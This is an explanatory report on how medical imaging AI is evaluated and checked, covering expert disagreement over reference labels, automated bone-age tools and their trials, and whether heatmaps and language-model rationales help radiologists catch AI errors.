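Adjudication also takes a lot of work. In *Doctor's Orders*, an evaluation of commercial chest X-ray AI, 203 of 477 patients needed a second, joint reading because the first readers disagreed.

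Even a panel that agrees can be wrong. *Screening mammography*, a Danish study of 54,808 women, checked readers' decisions against the women's later outcomes, counting cancers that appeared between screens as misses. The first reader found 65.6% of the cancers, the second found 61.6%, and the two together, after consensus, found 72.0%. Consensus still missed 162 of 578 cancers, including some that probably nobody could have seen. A test that used the consensus as its ground truth would label all 162 women healthy.

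### Keeping the disagreement in the score

When a majority vote decides the correct label, an image that split five experts three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects comparisons between AI and doctors. If three of five experts call an X-ray positive, a sixth expert has roughly a 60% chance of doing the same. A typical expert will therefore score about 60% on a set of such X-rays, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

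Researchers tested this question on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset in which five radiologists had set the reference answers. Three other radiologists were 95% accurate where the five had agreed unanimously and 63% accurate where they had split three to two. The split cases also hid the weaknesses of AI models. The radiologists' F1 score for spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices was 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 0.22 above the scores of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the split cases, it dropped to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76.

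A claim that AI performs "as well as radiologists" may therefore only mean that the test contained many disputed cases. Elangovan and colleagues and *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* both recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. REVEAL-CXR cannot be used this way for the most disputed cases, because Wei and colleagues chose its final 200 X-rays from the 381 whose labels at least two of three radiologists had fully accepted.

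Lionetti and colleagues instead put the disagreement into the score itself. They give each image a value *p*, the share of experts who call it positive, and calculate a "soft" AUC:

soft AUC = Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*⁺*n*⁻)

The sum covers every pair in which the tool gives image *j* a higher score than image *i*. Here *n*⁺ is the total of all the *p* values, and *n*⁻ is the total of all the (1 − *p*) values. If the experts all agree on every image, the formula gives the ordinary AUC.

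If all the experts call one image positive, 60% call a second positive and none call a third positive, a majority vote labels the first two positive and the third negative. Any tool that ranks the third image last then has an AUC of 1. Soft AUC also depends on the order of the first two. It is 0.89 for a tool that ranks the unanimous image above the disputed one and 0.71 for a tool that reverses them. Lionetti and colleagues used soft AUC to rescore four image networks on chest X-rays, and the top-scoring network changed for several findings.

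Soft scores have limits too. They require every expert's individual vote, which developers often do not release. And if 60% of experts see a nodule, that does not mean the chance of a nodule is 60%, since the same shadow may have misled all of them.

Statisticians have also developed methods that treat the true answer as unknown and estimate it along with each reader's error rate. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) lists several, including STAPLE, which does this for outlines, such as the outline of a tumour. In their simplest form, these methods assume that readers make mistakes independently. If two radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, these methods will count their agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

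### Are accuracy claims unsound where the truth is contested?

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that 94% accuracy against contested labels is a real result, but does not mean that the AI matches clinical reality 94% of the time. This conclusion is better than dismissing such figures, because a hospital can use a tool's score against a panel if it also knows how often another radiologist would agree with the same panel, preferably on the undisputed cases. A vendor's claim is unsound if it presents agreement with the panel as correctness, or compares the tool's score with one from a different panel.

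For cancer, labels based on patients' later outcomes largely solve the problem of expert disagreement, and Quinn and colleagues' data show that a screening programme can collect these labels for hundreds of thousands of women. Hospitals still have to wait years for the outcomes and decide how late a cancer can appear and still count as missed, but these problems are much smaller than not knowing whether the reader or the tool was right.

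Experts may disagree about the right answer even for a tool that looks for cancer, depending on what it marks. Urbanside's lung software circled nodules, most of which never become cancer. Follow-up can show whether the software circled the ones that did, but not whether it should have circled a harmless 3 mm spot.

Bone age has no later outcome that could settle a disagreement, because the term refers to how closely a hand matches the standards in an atlas. Adding readers can make the reference more stable, and developers can report how widely the readers' estimates vary. If a tool's error is smaller than that variation, the tool may be as good as the experts or slightly better, but comparing it with their readings cannot show which.

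## Can a radiologist check an automated bone-age reading?

A radiologist can usually catch an automated bone age that is wrong by several years, but not one that is wrong by a few months, because two radiologists reading the same hand often differ by more than that. Some software makes the larger errors easier to trace by showing which bones it used and what age it gave each one. In a large randomized trial from 2021, radiologists who saw an AI reading were faster and slightly more accurate on average, although accuracy fell at one of the six hospitals.

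### Two ways to read a hand

*Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) defines bone age as the age at which half the children in a reference population have reached the maturity seen on the X-ray. A bone age far behind the child's real age can point to a hormone deficiency or poor nutrition, and one far ahead can point to early puberty. Doctors also use bone age to predict adult height and to time surgery on legs of unequal length.

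Above the age of seven, the standard deviation of bone age among healthy children of the same age is about one year, so roughly a third of them have a bone age more than a year above or below their real age. Doctors commonly call a child's development delayed or advanced only when the gap exceeds two standard deviations.

Radiologists usually assess bone age by finding the closest match in the Greulich–Pyle atlas, first published in 1950. According to *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment*, the atlas is based on studies of children in Ohio between 1931 and 1942. They look at which small wrist bones have formed, how wide the growing ends of the finger bones are, and whether those ends have fused with the shafts. Many hands fall between two atlas images. In *A comparison of two artificial intelligence-based methods for assessing bone age* (2024), two radiologists in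 Istanbul chose the midpoint when a hand had all the features of one age and only some features of the next.

In the Tanner–Whitehouse method, the reader scores each of 20 bones by comparing it with a series of described stages, then adds up the scores and converts the total into an age. This leaves a record of how the reader reached the result, but it is slow. *A Study to Evaluate Accuracy and Validity* cites average reading times of 7.9 minutes for Tanner–Whitehouse and 1.4 minutes for the atlas.

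### How far readers differ

*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which twelve readers' ratings of the same images had a standard deviation of 0.58 years, or seven months. The standard deviation was 0.68 years for the six readers who rated the 200 test images of a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). If such errors follow a bell curve, two readers will differ by eight or nine months on average.

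Some disagreements between readers are much larger. *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment* (Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of children with legs of unequal length in which readers differed by more than two years in 10% of cases.

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy*, report a correlation of 0.993 between repeated readings by each of their two experts. But correlations are high whenever the children's ages range widely. In a group whose bone ages have a standard deviation of five years, that correlation would still allow one expert's two readings of the same hand to differ by nearly six months on average.

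### One number from the whole image

The network that won the RSNA competition, built by the Canadian company 16 Bit, goes from image to answer without producing a result for any single bone:

1. The user uploads an X-ray of the left hand and enters the child's sex, because girls' bones mature earlier.
2. The application shrinks the image to 500 by 500 pixels.
3. A group of neural networks processes the whole image together with the sex.
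4. The application displays one bone age.

On the competition's test images, this number differed from the average of the six readers by 4.3 months on average.

The radiologist can check the network's inputs by confirming that the image shows the correct child's left hand, the right way up, and that the recorded sex is correct. They can also estimate the bone age themselves and compare it with the automated reading. If the two ages differ, the output doesn't show whether the network misjudged the thumb, the wrist or the whole hand.

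Neural networks can work differently. *Retrospective Clinical Trial* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep-learning tool built on Tanner–Whitehouse scoring.

### An average of separate bones

BoneXpert, which the Danish company Visiana launched in 2009, uses an older kind of machine learning and rates bones separately. Martin and colleagues, one of whom works for Visiana, describe version 3:

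1. The software outlines the bones and drops any whose shape or density is unlike what it learned to expect.
2. It estimates a bone age from each of the 21 tubular bones, which are the long bones of the fingers and palm and the two forearm bones.
3. It drops any bone whose age is too far from the average. The limit is 2.4 years in children over seven and shrinks to 1.2 years at birth.
4. It averages the bones that remain, and rejects the whole image if fewer than eight are left.
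5. It also rejects images that are too blurred or too heavily sharpened, and nearly mature hands in which it cannot use the radius, the forearm bone that goes on changing longest.

The result is a copy of the X-ray with an outline and an age on each bone. In one published example, a girl aged 7.6 years has an average bone age of 7.38 years.

A radiologist can check much more with BoneXpert's output. They can see whether an outline has slipped off its bone, which bones the software left out, and whether a few unusual bones are pulling the average up or down. The output would also have settled the argument at Urbanside about whether the algorithm used the wrist bones, because BoneXpert reports them separately.

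The outlines do not show why a finger bone of a certain shape counts as 7.4 years and not 8. The developers also trained the model for each bone to predict the age of the whole hand, so the figure printed on a finger is not an independent measurement of that finger. In a Los Angeles dataset, BoneXpert's error was 0.75 years for African American girls and about 0.5 years for girls in the other three ethnic groups. A radiologist could not notice this difference by looking at one outlined hand.

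Tools that show the individual bones do not seem to be much less accurate than those that don't. Pape and colleagues ran five tools, including BoneXpert and several deep-learning systems, on X-rays of 306 children in Leipzig and compared the results with the average of three experts. Within the age range that covers about 90% of examinations, the tools' average errors differed by less than half a month, and the differences were not significant. The study was too small to rule out slight differences, but a hospital would have little reason to choose a harder-to-check tool for its accuracy.

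### What "11 years 8 months" means

Bone-age readings such as 11 years and 8 months puzzled the radiologists at Urbanside because the atlas images are a year apart, so nobody can recognise such an age from them by eye. The software calculates the months, either by averaging across many bones or by using a network that can output any value on a continuous scale.

Martin and colleagues define the true bone age of an X-ray as the average that a very large number of experts would give it. This makes it possible to estimate the software's error. On the 200 competition images, BoneXpert's typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.45 years against the average of six readers. That average is itself uncertain by 0.68/√6, or about 0.28 years. Removing this part leaves:

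error = √(0.45² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.35 years

Martin and colleagues get 0.33 because they use 0.31 for the uncertainty of the six-reader average, slightly more than their own formula gives. Either way, the error is about four months. So if the reading is 11 years 8 months, the average of many experts would probably fall between 11 years and 12 years 4 months.

A single radiologist's reading is less certain than that. If the radiologist's standard deviation is 0.58 years and the software's error is 0.35, the gap between their readings has a standard deviation of √(0.58² + 0.35²), about eight months. They would differ by more than 16 months in about one case in twenty even if neither had made an unusual mistake. A radiologist who reads 12 years has no reason to object to a software reading of 11 years 8 months or to adopt it as a correction. A gap of two years is a good reason to check the image,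 the sex entered and the individual bones.

The months can still be useful when doctors follow a child over time. During growth hormone treatment, for example, they want to know how much the bone age has advanced since the last X-ray. If different radiologists read the two images, much of the apparent change may be a difference between the readers, whereas software applies the same rule to both images.

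### The trial at six US centres

In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Improves Radiologist Performance in Skeletal Age Assessment* (2021), Eng, Khandwala and colleagues tested a whole-image network during routine work with 93 radiologists at six centres. They randomly assigned each examination to be read with or without the AI's estimate, which the radiologist could accept or change. They then compared the age in the signed report with the average reading of four radiologists who worked without AI.

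| | Without AI (739 examinations) | With AI (792 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Errors over 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Errors over 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. According to its registration, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the trial excluded examinations that a trainee had read first. Its results therefore apply to qualified radiologists who are the first to read a hand X-ray.

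The AI's effect differed between hospitals. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, reports that accuracy fell at one centre when radiologists used the AI. They were better readers than radiologists at the other centres, but they more often changed accurate AI readings for the worse. Overriding the AI cannot fully explain the fall, because radiologists who ignored it completely would have been as accurate as they were without it. Perhaps the AI's reading sometimes led them to abandon good readings of their own. The fall could also be due to chance, because the 1,531 examinations were spread over six centres, an average of only about 255 each.

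Two examinations from the trial show how hard it is to know when to override the AI's reading. Both were in the group read without AI, but the researchers also had the network's readings.

| | AI | Radiologist | Panel of four | Real age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 46 months | 69 months | 41 months | 76 months |
| Boy | 126 months | 105 months | 100.5 months | 140 months |

The radiologist's and the AI's bone-age readings differed by almost two years in each case. The AI's reading was close to the panel's for the girl, and the radiologist's was close to the panel's for the boy. A radiologist would have known from the size of the gap to look again, but could not have used it to tell which reading was more accurate.

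David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, doubted in an accompanying editorial that the improvement mattered to patients. Average accuracy improved by 0.59 months, or about 18 days, which is far less than the normal variation between children. Rubin also thought that saving 40 seconds a few times a day might not justify buying the software, and he warned hospitals that their own results might differ.

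He is right about the average. The stronger case for the software is that it reduced large errors. By the trial's percentages, the number of examinations with a reading more than two years from the panel's fell from about 13 to about 4. An error of that size could change a diagnosis, but the trial did not measure whether any child's treatment changed.

Rubin also objected to the ground truth. He suggested that developers stop training AI on radiologists' readings, because large databases could now support forecasts that radiologists can't make unaided. The Leipzig study gives his objection some support. Pape and colleagues also ran the software on hand X-rays of 1,653 children examined after injuries, and it overestimated the real age of adolescent girls by about 11 months. The pattern appeared across the tools, so its likely source is the atlas of 1930s children. A radiologist who checks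 the software against the same atlas will repeat the error.

### Who gains from agreeing with the software?

Chang and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to give an AI output more weight than it deserves. Six radiologists in Taipei (two senior, two mid-level and two junior) each read 200 hand X-rays with and without an AI reading, at a rate of 100 images a month for four months. When they could see the AI's bone-age estimate, they noted whether they agreed with it.

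With AI, the mean error fell from 0.74 to 0.46 years, and the share of readings off by more than a year fell from 24.0% to 8.4%. The senior radiologists each rejected 65 AI readings, while the two junior ones rejected 18 and 27. Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists were more prone to automation bias.

The results fit this conclusion poorly. The AI alone had a mean error of 0.26 years, lower than that of any of the six radiologists using it. The junior radiologist who rejected only 18 readings had the lowest error of the six, 0.30 years. By this measure, the radiologists mostly gave the AI less weight than it deserved, which is called automation neglect. Seniority does not fully explain the rejections either, since one mid-level radiologist rejected only 23.

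However, the accuracy measure favours the AI, because the same two experts supplied the reference ages for both the test and the 1,971 local images used in training. The network had therefore learned to read hands as they do. A radiologist with slightly different but equally defensible habits would score as less accurate every time they overruled it.

Accepting nearly every AI reading was a good strategy in the study. To test for automation bias, the researchers would need to include wrong readings on purpose and count how often radiologists accepted them. Junior radiologists who accept nearly everything would then do badly on those cases.

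### Upside-down hands, flowers and cars

The 16 Bit network can fail in ways no radiologist would. In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) gave the free online version 50 images from each of eight categories, only one of which contained children's hands. The application returned a bone age for every image in about a second, including the flowers, cars, houses and human faces. For chest X-rays of children aged one to five, the average result was 11.2 years.

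An X-ray filed under the wrong body part could reach the software, though someone is unlikely to upload a picture of a flower by accident. Yi and colleagues note that a separate commercial version may have had a check for unsuitable images.

In a more realistic test, described in AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), researchers at the University of Maryland rotated and flipped real hand X-rays, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, or inverted black and white. The network did about as well on unaltered images from a dataset it had never seen as on the competition's own images. When the researchers turned the X-rays upside down, the mean error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months. Every type of alteration except adding a left or right marker increased the error.

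A representative of 16 Bit asked how often such images occur in practice. The presenter, Samantha Santomartino, conceded that some alterations were extreme but said that rotated images were not uncommon and that milder changes also caused errors. A radiologist who looks at the image can easily spot an upside-down hand, but will find it harder to connect a slight change in contrast with a wrong bone age, because the hand still looks normal.

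Developers can reduce the problem by training a network on deliberately altered images. In *Iterations on a Classic* (2024), a network trained this way had a mean error of 5.6 months on images with the same kinds of alteration. This does not show how it would handle alterations its developers had not anticipated. BoneXpert rejects unsuitable images, such as chest X-rays and inverted images, and Martin and colleagues invite readers to test the rejection step online with their own images.

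Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) recommend in an RSNA model record that a physician oversee the network's use and that hospitals control image quality. They caution that their results apply to this particular network, which is no longer publicly available.

### How often users override it

Thodberg and colleagues surveyed European radiologists whose departments used BoneXpert. Of the 97 who replied, 40% said they never changed its bone-age reading, and another 43% said they changed it in fewer than 5% of cases. At Urbanside, radiologists corrected their tool's reading in about two-thirds of cases.

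BoneXpert may have been more accurate, or easier to accept because it showed how it reached its readings. But the Urbanside figure is based on what radiologists did, while the European figure is based on what survey respondents remembered. Only 34% of those invited to the survey answered, their hospitals had all chosen to buy BoneXpert, and the survey's lead author worked for Visiana.

When asked what mattered most to their trust in BoneXpert, 71% of the radiologists chose the performance data and published studies, and 46% chose the automatic rejection of doubtful images. Only about 31% chose the outlines and ages of individual bones, which let a radiologist check the reading.

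Martin and colleagues offer some evidence that it is sensible to override BoneXpert only rarely. Among 8,250 X-rays from Tübingen, the software and the original reader differed by more than 1.8 years on 121. Three doctors reread these without seeing either result. BoneXpert was closer than the original reader to the doctors' average in 103 cases. It differed from that average by more than 1.5 years in 6 cases, compared with 72 for the original readers. However, the three doctors co-wrote the paper, and the developers had used the Tübingen images to train the software.

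Automated bone-age tools agree with radiologists less often for some illnesses than for others. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool from the French company Gleamer with 1,516 routine reports in Dresden, written before the hospital had such software. The tool and the radiologist gave the same age in 45% of cases and differed by more than six months in about 40%. They gave the same age for 61% of children with orthopedic problems but for only 10 of 37 with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder that can speed up bone growth. The radiologists knew each child's age and illness, which may have influenced them. Because only one radiologist read each X-ray, the study cannot show whether the tool or the radiologist was right when they differed.

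### Use without a radiologist

Visiana designed BoneXpert to replace the radiologist's bone-age reading completely. In the survey, 33% of respondents let it do so, and 17% said they no longer looked at the image. Departments with fewer examinations were more likely to let the software replace the radiologist's reading (41%) than busier ones (25%).

Most of the others looked at the X-ray for signs of disease, such as abnormal bone development. Sixty percent gave this reason, and only 14% wanted to make sure the bone age was correct. Thodberg and colleagues therefore advise hormone specialists not to bypass the radiologist.

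The software rejects some of these children's images but accepts others. BoneXpert rejected only 0.4% of about 14,000 competition images for having too few usable bones. One image it accepted showed the hand of a girl with a missing finger and a thumb that surgeons had probably made from her index finger. Ten of the 21 bones passed its checks, two more than it needed, so it reported a bone age.

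## Do heatmaps and written explanations help radiologists check AI findings?

A heatmap can point a radiologist to a part of the image worth examining, but it is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. In experiments, heatmaps and similar markings made radiologists more likely to accept correct AI results but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Written explanations have much the same weakness, because when the AI is wrong, a well-argued explanation convinces more readers than a badly argued one.

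### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation map, is one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. It works on convolutional networks, which search an image for patterns in layer after layer. By the last of these layers, the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. As *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes for chest X-rays, Grad-CAM uses this last layer to find the areas relevant to one output:

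1. It takes one score, such as the score for pneumonia, and calculates how much the score would change if each value in the grids rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
2. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives every grid a single weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top in colour.

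In symbols, with *y* for the score, *A*ₖ for grid number *k* and *Z* for the number of cells in a grid:

weight *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × the sum of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over all cells

heatmap = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Suppose the last layer has two grids of four cells each. The gradients for the first grid are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The gradients for the second average −0.25, so its pattern counts against pneumonia.

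| Part of the image | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | 0.5 × grid 1 − 0.25 × grid 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The heatmap will be brightest in the upper right of the X-ray. This shows the radiologist that the area raised the score most, but not which pattern the network found there, because the heatmap adds all the grids together. Grad-CAM also replaces the negative total in the upper left with zero, which hides the evidence against pneumonia there.

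Real networks have many more grids, but each one is still coarse. A typical network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to grids of 7 by 7 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell covers a square 5 cm across, much larger than most lung nodules. Enlarging the grid turns these squares into a smooth heatmap that looks more precise than it is.

### Where the score came from, and whether the tissue is diseased

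A heatmap can show a radiologist which part of an image produced the AI's score without showing whether the tissue there is diseased. For example, if a network gives a high pneumonia score because of a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate heatmap will highlight the marker. The radiologist then has a good reason to distrust the score, but still has to examine the lungs to find out whether the patient has pneumonia.

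Like the circles at Urbanside, a heatmap can also fall on real disease without showing what the network responded to.

Researchers test whether a heatmap reflects the network by changing the network and seeing whether the heatmap changes. They use a separate test to check whether the heatmap falls on disease, comparing it with a radiologist's outline.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced the best-known tests of the first kind. A simple formula, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, illustrates the reasoning. If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input affects the result three times as strongly as the second. A gradient-based explanation consists of those two numbers, so replacing the weights with random ones should change the explanation.

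The researchers also replaced a network's learned weights with random values, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps from before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what the labelled objects looked like. If a heatmap method gives nearly the same picture for the altered network as for the normally trained one in either test, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

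*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM), produced heatmaps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Such a heatmap can still look convincing on an X-ray if it traces the edges of ribs and organs, which appear in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

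The tests themselves have drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and its heatmaps differed from those of a random network, so it passed a test it had failed in the original version.

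A method that fails on one kind of image may thus be informative on another, so a hospital cannot assume that a result from everyday photographs holds for chest X-rays. A heatmap can also pass the test, by changing when the network changes, and still be wrong about what the network used. As the 2021 paper points out, nobody generally knows what the correct heatmap would look like.

### How often the colour falls on the disease

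Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison of heatmaps with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven heatmap methods on networks that detect ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the ground truth, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely people agree.

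Saporta and colleagues measured overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, how often the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the ground-truth outline. The two measures can differ widely. In one example, a heatmap for fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078, but its brightest point was in the right place.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, with overlap 76% lower and a hit rate 66% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times on the same X-ray, as expected from such a coarse grid. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

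A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its heatmaps locate a finding, as the results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices show. The network detected devices with an AUC of 0.969, one of its highest scores, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network recognised devices from something nearby or Grad-CAM failed to show what the network had used.

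These results may also overstate the heatmaps' accuracy, because Saporta and colleagues compared outlines only on X-rays where the finding was present and the network had detected it. Radiologists most need help when the network raises a false alarm, and in those cases there is no diseased area for the heatmap to mark.

In *PulmoX-Net*, published in May 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a chest X-ray network and judged that 95 corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review did not cover heatmaps from its mistakes. Even in this sample, the clinicians saw signs in nine heatmaps that the network had responded to an artifact, meaning something in the image that was not part of the patient's anatomy.

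Another approach is to build a network whose result can be traced to parts of the image without a separate heatmap method. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a chest X-ray network that works patch by patch, much as BoneXpert works bone by bone. On the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues had used, its average AUC was 0.907, against 0.908 for a conventional network. Across a wider set of 14 findings, its sensitivity was 76%, compared with 80% for the conventional network, but its specificity was slightly higher. A developer would give up little accuracy by choosing this design. It shows which parts of the image produced the score, but a radiologist still has to judge whether the highlighted patch is diseased.

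### What heatmaps do to radiologists' decisions

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps on 113 US radiologists. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The radiologists knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

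| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI results followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved overall accuracy only by reducing false alarms. They did not help radiologists find more lesions. Based on the figures, radiologists appear to have correctly cleared about 77% of the 43 healthy X-rays with a heatmap and 68% without one, a difference of about four X-rays.

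Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI in Senoner and colleagues' study was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. On average, radiologists overruled about 2.5 of those five errors with a heatmap and 2.9 without. With so few errors, the difference is weak evidence that heatmaps do harm. Still, it is the opposite of what Senoner and colleagues had expected, even though their discussion credits heatmaps with helping people overrule the AI when it was wrong.

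The prediction held in a parallel experiment with workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected pictures of circuit boards. With heatmaps, the workers overruled 97% of the AI's errors, compared with 86% without. A likely reason for the contrast with radiologists is that a worker can usually see whether a component is missing from the highlighted part of a circuit board, whereas a radiologist may look at a highlighted patch of lung and still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

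Heatmaps do not always improve accuracy. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight only surveyed clinicians' opinions.

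### Boxes and example images

A 2022 experiment compared two kinds of explanation, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The participants were 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest specialized in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice and explanations that radiologists had prepared. The researchers presented the advice as coming from "ChestAId", an AI about as accurate as experts. Six of the eight suggestions were correct and two, chosen at random, were wrong.

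The study varied the type of explanation physicians saw. Some saw a local explanation, which gives the basis for one result. It was a box around the important area of the X-ray. Others saw a global explanation, which conveys how a tool works in general. It was a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray.

| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray (local) | Typical example (global) |
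|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians did better with boxes than with examples. The benefit was clearest for findings that are easy to overlook. For a rib fracture, 64% of physicians got the diagnosis right with a box, compared with 46% with an example. When the advice was wrong, the type of explanation made no significant difference, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

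Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The physicians did not rate boxes as significantly more useful than examples, so asking radiologists which explanation they prefer does not reliably show how it affects them.

Neither type of explanation protected physicians from bad advice. On the same eight X-rays, accuracy was about 60 to 70 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. The type of explanation had a much smaller effect. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation. It probably shows local explanations at their best, because experts placed the boxes and a real heatmap would mark the wrong area more often.

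An earlier experiment compared advice with and without markings on the X-ray, using only correct advice. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that the markings significantly helped doctors who were not radiologists. Radiologists improved only slightly, possibly by chance, but became more confident in their diagnoses.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians when an AI is using the wrong part of the image, which is when heatmaps ought to be most valuable. Among clinicians in 13 US states, a normal AI with heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The study also included deliberately biased AI models, whose heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy fell seriously with these models,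 and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The heatmaps in that experiment correctly showed what the biased models had used, but the clinicians either did not notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant or did not conclude that they should ignore the result. Radiologists might do better because they know more about what a sick lung looks like on an X-ray, but the study did not test them as a group.

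Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in four of seven imaging studies. This increase is useful only if clinicians place the extra trust in correct results.

### Written reasons

Language models can explain a diagnosis in writing. These explanations give a radiologist more to check than a heatmap does, because they name the features that supposedly support the diagnosis.

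A study in *Radiology* in August 2026 tested how such rationales affect readers of different expertise. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with help from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%.

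Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion from the model (odds ratio 0.79), but also more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). The latter effect would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis to 63%. Greater expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (0.54), which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model instead suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported it with a persuasive description of the CT scan. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed it at first, but all five got it right after reading the model's explanation, which connected a ring-shaped sign on the CT with the rapid growth of cavities in his lung.

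In both cases, the explanation described real features of the scan well enough to be convincing. To reject the wrong diagnosis, a reader had to know that the same features could also fit something else. This explains why expertise partly protected readers.

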